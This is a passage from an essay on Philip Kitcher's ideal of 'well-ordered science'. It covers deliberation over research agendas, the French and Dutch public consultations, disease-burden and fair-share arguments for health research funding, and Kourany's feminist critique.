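In his review in Issues in Science and Technology, Jamieson asks whether a research agenda is acceptable because of its contents or because of how people chose it. If the contents make it acceptable, Kitcher needs a list of good outcomes, and any such list will be controversial. If the process makes it acceptable, he has to accept whatever the deliberators choose, even if they abandon particle physics for a war on ageing. Jamieson suspects that Kitcher avoids the choice by assuming that the process will produce the results he already favours, such as a mixture of practical and curiosity-driven research.

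Kitcher's remarks about hair loss seem to bear this out, since he decided what deliberators would think of it without consulting any. Still, his prediction is fairly safe, because he stipulates that the deliberators take one another's needs seriously, and such people are unlikely to rank baldness above a fatal disease. *The Proper Ends of Science* argues that Kitcher's account must ultimately be explained in moral terms, and this is the best way out of the dilemma. The process already includes a moral commitment to treating people as equals, which rules out some agendas but leaves many others open.

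This answer requires Kitcher to defend the moral commitment itself, because people who reject it have no reason to care what the deliberators would say. He attempts this in his 2011 theory of ethics. He also has to accept whatever the deliberators choose when more than one choice is compatible with equal respect. For example, if they understood particle physics and still preferred to fund research on ageing, he could not call their science badly ordered.

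### Real and imagined discussion

The political theorist Mark Brown (not Matthew Brown, who reviewed Kitcher's 2011 book) argued for real deliberation in 2004. According to Mattarollo, he argued that imagined discussions can't produce the collective learning that real ones do. He thought Kitcher cared more about what government could do for the public than about what the public could do through government. Modern democracy depends on citizens seeing politics as something they have to do themselves, and Brown feared that Kitcher's approach would weaken this attitude.

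Defenders of real deliberation also appeal to consent, with less success. *Democracy as Uninformed Non-Consent* argues that democracies can't serve as vehicles of consent, let alone informed consent. A citizen who votes against a research programme still pays for it, and hardly anyone chooses a candidate over the science budget. Accountability is a better argument. Citizens can question a real committee, publicise its mistakes and vote out the politicians who appointed it. It is much harder to show that an official is wrong about what ideal deliberators would want.

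Kitcher points out, however, that real discussions are imperfect and expensive. NASA's forum brought 183 people together to discuss a few questions about space exploration, and a whole research budget raises thousands more. Good organisers can inform the participants and stop confident ones from dominating, but they can't include people who have not been born. Participants in a rich country may also overlook malaria because none of them has had it.

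An imagined discussion is useful because a real public can make mistakes. If a vote were enough to make an agenda right, nobody could criticise a country that voted to ignore malaria. The vote authorises the government to spend the money, but critics can still argue that informed and considerate people would have spent it differently. Keren accepts this use of Kitcher's ideal and suggests treating a mismatch with the imagined deliberators' choice as a possible sign that an institution has gone wrong. Individuals can also use the ideal to check whether they have given too much weight to their own interests.

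Keren finds a similar use for deliberative polls. The participants have much the same interests as the rest of the public, but they learn more of what scientists know. Suppose scientists want to fund a line of research and the public does not. If the participants come to agree with the scientists, ignorance probably explains much of the public's opposition. If they learn the facts and still object, the scientists should consider whether their own interests differ from the public's, or whether people have reason to distrust them.

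Keren thinks the public's actual ignorance matters even if a poll can show what people would think without it. If an informed hypothetical decision had authority, it would make no difference whether citizens learned their science from Fox News or from Scientific American, as long as officials knew what they would have decided after proper tutoring. Keren considers widespread false belief a serious threat to a democracy's legitimacy. So even if a poll shows that informed citizens would support malaria research, the agency still has to persuade the uninformed ones, who pay for the research and can elect a government that will cancel it.

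## Whether anyone can know what ideal citizens would choose

The malaria example so far rests on the assumption that a health minister can find out what ideal deliberators would want. Kitcher's standard can guide the minister's budget only if somebody can tell what it requires, which means predicting the outcome of an enormous imaginary discussion.

Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can predict what ideal citizens would choose. This objection is more fundamental than Longino's question about companies. Kitcher answered Longino by separating the goal from the means of reaching it, but his answer assumes that people can at least identify the goal.

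### Rawls's choosers and Kitcher's

Kitcher's ideal for the research agenda is an outcome, rather than a procedure like free elections. He insists in his 2011 book that "any actual conversation of this type is impossible", so somebody has to work out the outcome without holding the conversation. On simpler matters, such as rules for animal experiments, he comes closer to treating the procedure itself as the ideal.

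The political philosopher John Rawls took on a similar task when he asked which principles of justice people would choose for their society if they didn't know who they would be in it. To make the problem as simple as he could, he assumed that the choosers are self-interested, all want the same basic goods and pick from a short list of principles. Because they know nothing about themselves, they have no personal differences to argue over, so one philosopher can work out the choice for all of them.

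Even so, philosophers still disagree about whether Rawls drew the right conclusion from his own set-up. Suppose the choosers compare two societies. In the first, half the people have 20 units of the basic goods and half have 100. In the second, half have 40 and half have 60. Choosers who want to avoid the worst outcome prefer the second society, while those who want the highest average prefer the first.

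None of these simplifications applies to Kitcher's deliberators. They bring every human perspective, including those of people not yet born, and they change their preferences as they listen to one another. They also have to produce a complete list of projects, with an amount of support for each. Kitcher admits that their decisions are often "hard to predict". He tends to discuss single questions, such as whether to fund the Human Genome Project. These look more manageable, but even a single answer depends on much of the rest of the list, because funding one project leaves less money for others.

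It might be easier to predict the principles the deliberators would adopt and then apply those principles to projects. Kitcher does this for medicine, where he expects the deliberators to match research to the suffering each disease causes, adjusted for how tractable the disease is. Larroulet Philippi replies that they could just as plausibly favour the worst-off patients, or refuse to penalise people for having a disease that is hard to study.

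The choice of principle makes a large difference. Suppose two diseases cause equal suffering, but each step of progress costs twice as much for the first as for the second, and a funder has €90 million. To get the most progress overall, it should spend everything on the second disease. To make an equal effort for both groups of patients, it should spend €45 million on each disease. To achieve equal progress for both, it should spend €60 million on the first and €30 million on the second. People who cared about one another's needs could defend any of these, and Kitcher's description of the deliberators isn't enough to tell which they would pick.

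### Comparing unlike fields

Medical research at least has a common measure in suffering, but no single measure covers medicine, education and cosmology. The physicist Alvin Weinberg described this problem in 1963, in a debate about how governments should choose between branches of science. As Larroulet Philippi quotes him, anyone who sets priorities for all of science has to measure "incommensurable" fields "on the same scale of values". Kitcher can't use objective well-being as that scale because he has rejected it.

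Kitcher's deliberators can avoid the difficulty, since they only need to decide how much they want each result. People make comparisons like this whenever they choose between a holiday and a new roof. But an official who isn't one of the deliberators can't work out from facts about galaxies or schools how much weight they would give each result, so Weinberg's problem remains for anyone who has to predict what the deliberators would decide.

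Larroulet Philippi also denies that a mini-public could tell us what ideal citizens would choose, because no real panel can represent every interest in the world, understand all the main lines of research, or be devoted to fulfilling the wishes of its other members. This is right if the panel has to reveal the whole agenda, but a panel could still provide evidence about part of it. If many different panels gave malaria more weight after learning about it, and the members who learned the most increased its weight the most, we could reasonably expect fully informed people to give it more weight too. The panels would not show how much more, or what people who weren't on them would have said, and a computer simulation of citizens would leave the same gaps.

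### Whether reform needs an ideal

Kitcher warns that reform without an ideal is a leap in the dark. This is hard to reconcile with Sen's observation that people can recognise an improvement in justice without a picture of perfect justice. Larroulet Philippi also uses Sen's argument that such a picture would not be enough to identify improvements.

Suppose the ideal budget includes €40 million for a vaccine trial that can't produce a result for less, but a government has only €35 million. If it spends all of this on the trial to get as close to the ideal as possible, it will get no result. It would do better to fund a smaller project that ranks lower in the ideal budget. The government needs to compare the options it actually has, and knowing the ideal budget isn't enough to do that.

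Kitcher's warning has some force, because a series of apparent improvements can lead to a bad result. A funder that moved a little money every year from basic research to the most urgent disease could defend each step and still end up with no basic research. A rough idea of the overall balance, such as a minimum share for basic research, would be enough to help the funder notice the problem, and it could defend that minimum without knowing every project on the ideal list. Larroulet Philippi has no objection to general ideals such as equality, only to the claim that reformers need a detailed picture of the end-state.

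This is a problem for Kitcher because reformers most need help with hard choices, such as whether to move money from astronomy to research on education, and nobody knows what the deliberators would say about those.

### Ruling options out

The ideal might still rule out some agendas even if it can't rank the rest. In the invented choice between malaria, dementia and dark matter, the chances of success with funding were 0.6 for the malaria vaccine, 0.2 for the dementia treatment and 0.3 for the dark matter discovery. Even if nobody knows how many points the deliberators would give each result, the vaccine is the best choice unless they would give the dementia treatment more than three times as many points as the vaccine, or the dark matter discovery more than twice as many. If neither is believable, the country should fund the vaccine.

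For second place, though, dark matter ranks above dementia only if the deliberators give it more than two thirds of dementia's weight, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it deserves that much. So we could use the standard to reject a budget that left out malaria, but not to decide which of the other two to include.

However, the verdict on malaria depends on the assumption that ideal deliberators wouldn't want a dementia treatment more than three times as much as a malaria vaccine. That assumption comes from the belief that people with malaria matter as much as anyone else, together with facts about how many of them there are and how badly they suffer. A critic could appeal to that belief directly, since imagining the deliberators adds no new information here, though it may help officials notice people they have forgotten.

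### The French nanotechnology debate

Governments have tried to consult real citizens about research, though with more limited aims than Kitcher's. In 2009, the French government asked its National Commission for Public Debate to organise a national discussion of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. *The Governance of «Well-Ordered Science», from Ideal Conversation to Public Debate* (Gaillard, 2013) compares this discussion with Kitcher's procedure step by step.

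The commission began with something like tutoring, compiling a large information file and testing it on scientific experts and a focus group of 15 lay people. Research bodies, trade unions, environmental groups and others added 51 documents setting out facts and their own positions. The commission then planned meetings across France that anyone could attend, instead of using a selected panel.

Turnout and website traffic fell short of the debate's targets. Organisers had to cancel some meetings because protesters with banners shouted so loudly. The protesters believed that the government had already decided to support nanotechnology, and that anyone who took part would be helping to legitimise the decision. Some evidence supported them. Funding agencies invited proposals for nanotechnology projects while the debate was still going on. The government took two years to respond to the debate's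 conclusions, and its response, in February 2012, opened with estimates of the size of the world market.

The debate also gave little guidance on priorities. Participants spent most of their time on risks and regulation, and because nanotechnology was the only subject, they never had to compare it with other research. Gaillard notes that ideal deliberators would have held an earlier discussion to decide which subjects needed a debate, and perhaps another discussion before that one.

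Kitcher wants deliberators to represent everyone, to be well informed and to engage with one another's needs. Gaillard concludes that a real debate has to trade these off. The people who know most about a field often work in it or campaign against it, so they are unlikely to change their minds. Informing a representative group takes a long time, while scientists and companies are competing with foreign rivals. Gaillard suggests holding public discussions routinely and making one institution responsible for both the discussions and the choice of projects. That would have prevented agencies from inviting proposals before the public had finished talking. Citizens would still need to discuss several fields together before anyone could learn how they would divide a budget.

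### The Dutch National Research Agenda

The Netherlands consulted the public about all of science at once. In November 2014, the government asked a coalition of universities, research organisations and employers to write a national research agenda. The agenda would steer science policy, according to de Haas in *National Research Agendas*. Ministers wanted only a few themes. In April 2015, the coalition invited everyone in the country to "ask a scientist a question", and a popular television talk show helped publicise the invitation.

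*From Vision for Science to Dutch National Research Agenda in 365 days*, the official account by the agenda's steering committee, reports 11,700 questions, 7,080 from individuals and 4,620 from organisations. A later evaluation estimated that about half came from the general public and half from the scientific world. The *Introduction* by de Graaf, Molenaar and Rinnooy Kan to a book about the agenda includes "What is the proper use of the word 'no' and what isn't?" among its examples.

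The organisers had planned to assess every question, but there were far too many. They used software to group similar questions, and five juries of scientists reorganised the groups into 248 clusters, each with one overarching question. About 900 people discussed these at three conferences, and the juries then cut the number to 195. A writing group, mostly staff from the coalition's member organisations, merged these into 140.

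The juries wanted ground-breaking questions that researchers could investigate within ten years. They also looked for prominent Dutch research groups able to do the work, or a convincing case for building that capacity. This test is sensible for a small country, but it favours established subjects. A question that scientists had long neglected would need someone to argue for it, and the people who had asked it were not on the juries.

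A more basic difference from Kitcher's procedure is that members of the public submitted questions before anyone had tutored them, and nobody asked them to weigh their questions against other people's. So the results show what people were curious about, but not what they would have given up to find out.

The coalition also did not choose a few themes. The steering committee explains that its members represented very different organisations that all wanted the result to reflect them, they had only nine months, and there was no extra money as an incentive to make hard choices. They had also decided that nobody who submitted a question should be disappointed. Instead of priorities, they offered 16 example "routes" (later 25), each linking questions on a broad subject.

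Molenaar, who was the agenda's secretary, defends the decision in *A Plurality of Voices* and recalls that nearly every organisation involved had feared losing money to the others. Molenaar argues that concentrating on a few themes can make a country's science less able to respond to new threats and opportunities, and that researchers first need to build connections between fields. This is a fair argument for supporting many fields, but the 140 questions are little use to a funder who has to decide what to cut, because they are broad enough to include every field.

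### What the Dutch agenda paid for

Funding came later, and Erasmus Magazine's *32 million for Dutch National Research Agenda* reports an early government contribution. In 2017, eight trial projects received up to €2.5 million each, and by 2020 the programme had a budget of €130 million. Most of its research money went to large consortia of researchers and outside partners, which competed for grants from NWO, the Dutch research council. NWO funded 17 projects from the first call for proposals and 21 from the second.

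An external committee reviewed the programme in *Excellentie door verbinding* (Externe evaluatiecommissie NWA 2022). It praised the agenda for bringing researchers together with outside partners, but found only a weak link between the public's questions and the research NWO funded. In the first call, applicants could treat the agenda as inspiration and did not have to start from its questions. After NWO tightened the rules, the networks of researchers and partners responsible for most routes still saw little or no connection between their agendas and the winning projects. Applicants reported that proposals that fitted a route well were regularly rejected, and that reviewers overemphasised conventional scientific excellence.

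Some routes also received much more money than others. The committee heard two possible explanations. One was that fields with more experience of building consortia wrote stronger applications, and their success gave them still more experience. The other was that the proposals differed so much in their scientific and social context that reviewers couldn't compare them properly. This is Weinberg's problem again. NWO tried to reduce it by, among other things, sorting the proposals into four groups of related routes, each with its own panel. Grouping makes the comparisons easier, but somebody still has to decide how much each group should get.

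The committee advised NWO to choose the most urgent social problems more clearly and to give outside partners an equal say in the choice. The education minister accepted this advice in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van OCW 2022). According to the letter, more than 1,600 organisations had taken part in projects, and nearly 900 of them were civil-society groups, companies, museums or public bodies. But these partners join particular projects and don't set priorities for the country.

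In 2015, the steering committee expected a fundamental review after about seven years, but the government later asked for a "light" update instead. The resulting *Portfolio voor onderzoek 2023 en verder* explains that NWO held no new public consultation because the agenda's foundation was still considered relevant. The routes revised their own plans, and all 140 questions stayed as they were. The questions predate the Covid-19 pandemic, so the public had no chance to say whether the pandemic had changed its priorities.

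### Exercises in 2025 and 2026

The agenda still funds a wide range of work. Universiteit Leiden's *NWO funding for five FWN projects within the Dutch Research Agenda* (2025) describes a round that supported sixty consortia, including one asking whether people can see a single photon, the smallest unit of light. VU Amsterdam's *Funding for research projects within the NWA ORC Round 2024* (2025) reports that fourteen larger consortia won about €6.8 million each in July 2025, or roughly €95 million in total. One is learning to repair donor livers by keeping them at body temperature, and another is using art to build support for climate justice. Both projects may be worthwhile, but members of the public did not have to choose between them.

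Government departments can also use the programme to pursue their own priorities. At the health ministry's request, NWO invited proposals for research on disability, with a budget of about €2.9 million (*Samen werken aan een inclusieve samenleving*, NWO 2025). TwynstraGudde's *Recommendations for Citizen Science* (2025), a consultants' report for NWO, recommends a separate fund for research that citizens start themselves. Such a fund would let some people pursue questions that professional researchers had overlooked, though it would favour groups with the time and confidence to apply.

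The Rathenau Instituut, which advises on science and society, notes in *Startnotitie bijeenkomst Toekomstbestendig financieren* (2025) that one Dutch government raised research funding sharply and the next cut it, while expectations grew that science would contribute to national security and technological independence. The institute is holding a series of meetings on how science can continue to serve a variety of social needs. In *Wetenschapsbeleid onder druk* (2026), it expects defence-related research to grow with Dutch and European money. The 140 questions can't be used to judge whether that growth is too large or too small, because the people who wrote them never decided how much any question was worth.

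## Disease burden as a test of the research agenda

Kitcher's main example of how his ideal can guide policy comes from medicine. Epidemiologists regularly estimate how much harm each disease does, and anyone can compare those estimates with research budgets. Kitcher thinks the comparison shows that the research agenda is badly ordered, because the diseases of poor people get far less research than considerate deliberators would give them. If he is right, at least one large part of science clearly falls short of the ideal.

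### The 10/90 gap and the fair-share principle

In the 1990s the Global Forum for Health Research, which promoted research on diseases that mainly affect poorer countries, coined the phrase "10/90 gap". It meant that less than 10% of the world's health research spending went to conditions that caused 90% of the disease burden, in the wording Wang (2026) quotes in *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research*. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025) note in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden* that researchers have disputed the basis for these figures, but that there is still a consensus that many high-burden diseases get disproportionately little research.

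The usual unit of disease burden is the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, which represents one healthy year of life lost. Epidemiologists add the years that people lose by dying early to the years they live with a disability:

DALYs = (deaths × remaining life expectancy) + (new cases × average duration × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for ideal health to 1 for a condition comparable to death. On a 1997 scale that Reiss and Kitcher reproduce, deafness falls between 0.24 and 0.36 and blindness between 0.5 and 0.7. Someone who dies with 60 years of life expectancy left adds 60 DALYs to the total. If the weight for blindness is 0.6, someone who goes blind and lives another 40 years adds 24.

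In 2004 James Flory and Kitcher used such estimates to argue for the fair-share principle. If research on two diseases is equally promising, each disease should get money in proportion to the suffering it causes. A respiratory infection that causes twice as much suffering as a certain cancer should therefore get about twice the funding. Reiss and Kitcher give these worldwide figures for 2001:

| Condition | Burden (million DALYs) | Research funding ($ million) | Dollars per DALY |
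|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46.5 | 288 | 6 |
| Tuberculosis | 34.7 | 378 | 11 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 148.2 | 9,402 | 63 |
| Diabetes | 16.2 | 1,653 | 102 |
| All conditions | 1,470 | 105,900 | 72 |

Malaria caused about 3.2% of the disease burden, so its fair share would have been roughly $3.3 billion, but it received about a twelfth of that. Cardiovascular disease also fell slightly below the average, although it is common in rich countries.

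Such figures are rough. Reiss and Kitcher also cite an estimate that malaria, tuberculosis, pneumonia and diarrhoea together received 0.31% of health research funding, yet in the table malaria and tuberculosis alone received twice that share. The burden estimates were also incomplete, because the World Health Organization (WHO) left out rabies and doctors without the right diagnostic tools missed many complications of tropical diseases. But correcting these omissions would make the neglect look worse, and diabetes already received sixteen times as much research funding per DALY as malaria.

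Drug companies have little reason to close the gap, because patients who live on a few dollars a day can't repay the cost of developing a drug. Reiss and Kitcher propose a two-part reform. The first part would gradually shorten drug patents and reserve them for treatments with a real medical benefit. Companies would also pay fees to an independent body, which would choose which drugs to test and would fund the trials. The second part would create a global health institute, similar to the NIH, for diseases of the poor. It could promise in advance to buy a successful drug, and it could pay for solutions that nobody can patent. For example, keeping dogs out of the house helps prevent Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found in Latin America.

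Reiss and Kitcher estimate that shorter patents would save American patients nearly $65 billion a year, because cheap generics would take over much of the market. Half of that would provide over $30 billion a year for neglected diseases and still leave each American about $110 better off. The plan assumes that companies would keep producing useful drugs on much lower revenue. Reiss and Kitcher admit that little is known about how the market would react, so they want to shorten patents in small steps and monitor the effects.

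### Research and disease since 1999

Schmallenbach and colleagues compared medical papers with disease burden from 1999 to 2021 to see whether scientists respond as diseases spread or decline, which figures for a single year can't show. Librarians label the papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, with standard terms, and 5,032 of these terms concern diseases. The researchers had GPT-4o, a large language model, judge whether each of these disease terms matched each of 180 causes of ill health in the Global Burden of Disease study, the main source of DALY estimates.

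To check the method, two cardiologists sorted the terms for cardiovascular disease by hand. The model classified 94.9% of papers correctly by their standard, compared with 67% for the older method, which relied on hospital diagnosis codes. The researchers found 8.6 million links between papers and diseases in 6.7 million papers, since one paper can concern several diseases.

They grouped the diseases into 16 broad categories and measured the mismatch with a statistic called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If p is a category's share of DALYs and q is its share of papers, the divergence is

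Σ p × ln(p / q)

The divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical and grows as they move apart. If there are only two diseases, each causing half the burden, and one gets 80% of the papers, the divergence is 0.22. If the neglected disease then declines to 35% of the burden, the divergence falls to 0.06, even though scientists' publishing hasn't changed.

Something similar happened in reality between 1999 and 2019, when the divergence fell by about half. Schmallenbach and colleagues found almost exactly the same fall when they kept each category's share of research at its 1999 level and let only the burden change, but no fall when they kept the burden fixed and let research change. Infections, nutritional deficiencies and disorders of pregnancy and early infancy had become less of a burden, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and in central and southern Asia, so their share of the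 burden moved closer to the small share of research they already had. The burden of cardiovascular disease and other non-communicable diseases grew and spread around the world without a matching change in research. The findings were the same when the analysis allowed ten years for research to respond to changes in the burden.

The response to Covid-19 showed that scientists can change direction quickly. The category that includes it rose from 3% of papers in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years. This suggests that funders could have changed the research agenda more than they did in the previous two decades, although few other health problems attract so much new money so fast.

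The study has two limits as a test of the fair-share principle. It counts papers instead of money, so a small survey counts as much as a large vaccine trial. It also can't show how far research caused the decline in infectious disease. If earlier research produced the vaccines and drugs that caused it, scientists deserve some credit for the better alignment, even though they did not change their priorities.

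Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the improvement to end. They project that, if recent trends continue, the divergence will at best stay level for ten years and will widen by about a third over two decades. By 2050 it would be about 50% higher than in 2021. It would widen faster if the United States stopped funding research led from other countries. Withdrawing that money over five years would leave the divergence 25% higher than otherwise, and a withdrawal lasting 20 years would undo almost half of the past improvement. Sub-Saharan Africa is especially exposed, because American public money supported 41% of the papers its scientists led on HIV and other sexually transmitted infections. These projections extend past trends, so they show what funders risk by doing nothing but can't predict what funders will decide.

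### Current spending on neglected diseases

Funding has also fallen for research on the diseases that first prompted the complaint. According to Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), a survey of funders, the world spent $4.17 billion on research and development for neglected diseases in 2023, almost the same as in 2022 but nearly $650 million below the 2018 peak. Governments provided 63% of it, their lowest share on record. The $30 billion a year that Reiss and Kitcher hoped to raise is about seven times the 2023 total.

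Tuberculosis research received $806 million in 2023, according to TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025). In September 2023, countries agreed at the United Nations to aim for $5 billion a year.

Even modest spending has produced results. Reiss and Kitcher's list of diseases that drug companies ignored included African sleeping sickness, which killed an estimated 48,000 people in 2002. In June 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo registered acoziborole, which cures the disease with a single dose of tablets. *Funders Float 'Natural Selection' For Non-Profit Neglected Disease Drug Developers* (Anderson, 2026) reports on the drug and on how shrinking aid is now putting pressure on the non-profits that develop such treatments. A new WHO report, covered in *Uneven And Fragile Progress Against Neglected Tropical Diseases* (Cullinan, 2026), finds that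 the burden of these diseases has fallen substantially but calls the trends "uneven and fragile".

### Back pain, malaria and the worst off

A clear mismatch between research and disease burden supports Kitcher's ideal only if ideal deliberators would choose the fair-share principle. Larroulet Philippi objects that they might put the worst-off patients first instead. Reiss and Kitcher hold that medical research must respect the principle whether or not one accepts Kitcher's account of the common good, and they do not derive it from the deliberation. The principle could therefore be right even if the ideal is wrong, but its appeal is poor evidence that the deliberators would choose it.

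Wang gives an example of how much the choice of principle matters. In 2019, back and neck pain caused 3.37% of the world's DALYs, and malaria and tuberculosis together caused 3.8%. If research on them were equally promising, a funder allocating $100 billion in proportion to DALYs would have to spend $3.37 billion on back and neck pain and only slightly more, $3.8 billion, on malaria and tuberculosis. Back and neck pain account for so many DALYs because so many people have them, though each sufferer usually loses far less health than a person with malaria.

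DALYs already give a severe condition more weight than a mild one, but they treat one person's loss of 40 healthy years as equal to 40 people losing one year each. Millum (2022), in *Should health research funding be proportional to the burden of disease?*, argues that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, and therefore proposes a severity-weighted version of the principle. Under this version, a patient whose disease is twice as bad as another's should have more than twice the claim on research.

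Millum supports this with a model of 100 patients and a budget of $12 million. The model includes a severe disease that causes 40 DALYs per patient and a milder one that causes 20. Each $1 million spent on a disease averts one DALY for every patient who has it.

| Patients | Aim | Severe disease | Milder disease | DALYs saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 severe, 25 milder | Fair share | $10.3m | $1.7m | 814 |
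| | Save the most DALYs | $12m | $0 | 900 |
| | Help the worst off | $12m | $0 | 900 |
| 25 severe, 75 milder | Fair share | $4.8m | $7.2m | 660 |
| | Save the most DALYs | $0 | $12m | 900 |
| | Help the worst off | $12m | $0 | 300 |

When the severe disease is also the more common one, the fair-share principle saves fewer DALYs and does less for the worst off than the alternative. When the severe disease is rarer, the principle is a compromise between saving DALYs and helping the worst off.

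The first case is weaker evidence for Millum's version than it appears. A severity-weighted share would also spend something on the milder disease, so it would save fewer than 900 DALYs too. In the model, every million does as much good as the last, which favours spending all the money on one disease. But as Millum says, nobody knows which research will succeed, so funders have good reason to spread their money. The argument for extra weight depends on the moral claim that the worst off should come first.

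If the deliberators accepted that claim, Millum's version would deal with Wang's example. Counting each DALY from malaria and tuberculosis twice would give those diseases more than twice as much funding as back and neck pain. But Millum doesn't say how large the extra weight should be, so the deliberators would have to decide. *Ethics and health research priority setting*, a literature review, found no direct discussion of how to trade a gain in overall health against a reduction in inequality.

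The answer also affects whether the projected rise in divergence is a problem. *Prioritarianism for Global Health* (2015) argues that funding should not follow the shift in disease burden from communicable to non-communicable diseases, because the worst off deserve priority. If that is right, some of the divergence that Schmallenbach and colleagues want funders to prevent would be justified.

### Whose burden counts, and when

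A funder also has to decide whose disease burden to count. Tuberculosis accounts for 0.08% of disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) in high-income countries but nearly 2% worldwide, according to Millum. In Kitcher's later ideal, the deliberators represent all human points of view, so they would use the global figure.

They also speak for people not yet born, which is a reason to consider future disease. Millum also argues for considering it, because research takes years to benefit patients. Dementia caused 3.5% of the world's deaths in 2016, and the WHO expects it to cause 7.1% in 2060. A funder who went by current deaths might give dementia only half the share of funding that its future deaths would justify.

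Judging one funder alone can also be misleading. In 2018, cancer received about 13% of the British government's disease-specific research money, although it caused nearly 20% of the country's DALYs. But charities spent far more on cancer than the government did, and its share of the combined total was about 26%. The 10/90 comparison avoids this problem because it covers spending worldwide.

### Cost, existing cures and social causes

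The fair-share principle makes an exception for diseases on which research has poor prospects. Wang points out that promising research can still be very expensive, as with cancer treatments that use radioactive materials, and a funder has to consider what else the money could achieve.

Kitcher's arbitrator would consider this, because the arbitrator compares every permitted way of dividing the budget, but the comparison need not lead to proportional shares. If the deliberators valued all DALYs equally, the arbitrator would spend all of Millum's $12 million on the more common disease. Proportional shares would save the most DALYs only if returns diminished in a particular way, for example if each doubling of any disease's budget removed the same fraction of its burden. The fair-share principle is therefore at best a rough guide to what Kitcher's procedure would recommend.

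The disease-burden test also ignores whether a cure already exists. *Defining Neglected Disease* uses the example of yaws, an infection of the bones and soft tissue that penicillin cures. India has eliminated it, with no new cases since 2004. Yaws gets little research because earlier research succeeded, and the $800 million that a new drug might cost would probably do more good if spent on distributing penicillin. A more convenient treatment could still help, because the usual form of penicillin needs refrigeration and a trained person to inject it. But to set priorities, a funder needs to know how much of a disease's burden new research could remove, which may be much less than the total.

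Wang's most distinctive objection is to the burden estimates themselves. The Global Burden of Disease study attributes each death to one cause, usually a disease or injury. When someone dies with both HIV and tuberculosis, the study attributes the death only to HIV. Smoking and lack of education contribute to many deaths but are not among the listed causes. Wang argues that dividing money according to such a list favours research on drugs over public health research, which could do more to reduce health inequality. For instance, research on helping people to stop smoking would reduce lung cancer, oesophageal cancer and heart disease, but the funders for each disease might leave it to the others.

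Millum suggests dividing the cost of such research among the diseases it would reduce. That could work for smoking, but it would be much harder for poverty, which affects most of the diseases on the list. The principle also lets funders choose the type of research, so they could spend malaria's share on finding better ways to distribute bed nets. Wang's objection therefore applies mainly to how people use the principle with the existing data.

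Wang would keep the principle but produce several versions of the burden estimates. One would count social causes alongside diseases, and another would group rare diseases together to show their combined burden. Each version would yield different fair shares from the same deaths and illnesses. Somebody would have to choose between them, and Wang thinks people should deliberate about the values behind that choice.

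### What the mismatch can establish

Most of these objections don't undermine the case against the 2001 agenda. Giving extra weight to severe disease or priority to the poorest patients would increase malaria's share. To defend the old budget, someone would have to show that malaria research was far less promising than diabetes research, or that existing treatments made malaria research unnecessary.

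Some evidence suggests that research on neglected diseases was promising. Reiss and Kitcher report that partnerships between public bodies and companies had only $76 million from 2000 to 2004, yet expected to produce eight or nine new drugs within five years. TB Alliance cites an estimate by Impact Global Health that such research returns more than 400 times its cost. However, both organisations want more of this funding, and a high average return does not show what an extra dollar would achieve.

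But this evidence gives little support to Kitcher's ideal over its rivals. Wang and Millum criticise the neglect of poor people's diseases without asking what ideal deliberators would choose, and a utilitarian could make the same criticism by counting the lives that more research might save. Funders need more help with choices where these views conflict, such as whether to move money from the remaining infectious diseases to heart disease in southern Asia. The fair-share principle might favour the move, while priority for the worst off might count against it, and the burden figures can't show which principle ideal deliberators would adopt.

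## Feminist and socially responsible science: whether a fair procedure is enough

Figures on disease burden can expose the neglect of an illness only if doctors recognise it and patients report it, and some neglect begins before either happens. Suppose a society has always regarded severe period pain as a normal part of being a woman. Its ideal deliberators learn everything scientists know and listen to one another respectfully, but they still give research on the pain almost no weight, because few women ask for it and scientists know little about the pain. The deliberators have followed Kitcher's procedure correctly, yet the resulting research agenda looks unjust.

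### Kourany's ideal

In a 2010 book, the philosopher Janet Kourany proposes the ideal of socially responsible science, on which research must meet sound social values and rest on sound evidence. Brown (2012), in *The source and status of values for socially responsible science*, explains that neither standard overrides the other. Careless research with good intentions falls short of this ideal, and so does rigorous research that serves racism. Kourany applies both standards at every stage of research, from the choice of questions to the use of results.

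She calls values sound if they "can be morally justified", a phrase that *Rehabilitating Neutrality* (2013) quotes from her book. She starts from the inequality between women and men. According to Forge's review, which shares the book's title, *Philosophy of Science after Feminism*, she opens with statements by international bodies such as UNICEF about women's lower wages, violence against women and the preference for sons. She then describes research that made inequality worse, including psychological studies implying that women's brains were inferior. She extends the argument to race, disability, sexual orientation and other struggles for justice.

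On this view, Kitcher's procedure is not enough because it doesn't test the values it produces. Kourany requires those values to be morally justified. If the deliberators still dismissed women's pain, their science could be well ordered in Kitcher's weak sense but would not be socially responsible.

Kourany's claim about research questions is less radical than her claim about evidence. Heather Douglas, a philosopher who restricts the role of values in judging evidence, lets them guide the choice of projects directly, and so does Kitcher. But Kitcher and Kourany disagree about whether those values need any justification beyond the deliberators' agreement.

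### Women's health research

American research on women's health shows how long neglect can last. In 1993, Congress passed a law on including women in medical research, which also formally established an Office of Research on Women's Health at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Thirty years later, Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to assess the results. Their report, *A New Vision for Women's Health Research* (2025), found that women's health received an average of 8.8% of NIH spending from 2013 to 2023. The share fell from 9.7% to 7.9% over the period, although the NIH budget grew. The National Academies committee estimated these figures itself, partly with a large language model, and criticised NIH's tracking system for counting some grants more than once.

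Much of the other 91% went to research on basic biology or diseases that both sexes get, rather than to men's health in particular. A clearer sign of neglect is that diseases that mainly affect women receive less money, relative to their burden, than those that mainly affect men. Women live longer than men but spend an average of nine years in poor health, 25% more time than men.

Part of the problem is that none of NIH's 27 institutes and centres gives priority to fibroids (growths in the womb) or endometriosis (in which tissue like the womb's lining grows elsewhere in the body). Another part is which questions researchers ask. Women now join clinical trials at the same overall rate as men, but most studies that enrol both don't analyse the differences between them, so including women did not ensure that the trials answered questions about women. Women are less likely than men to have cardiovascular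 disease but do worse after an acute attack, and there is little research on why.

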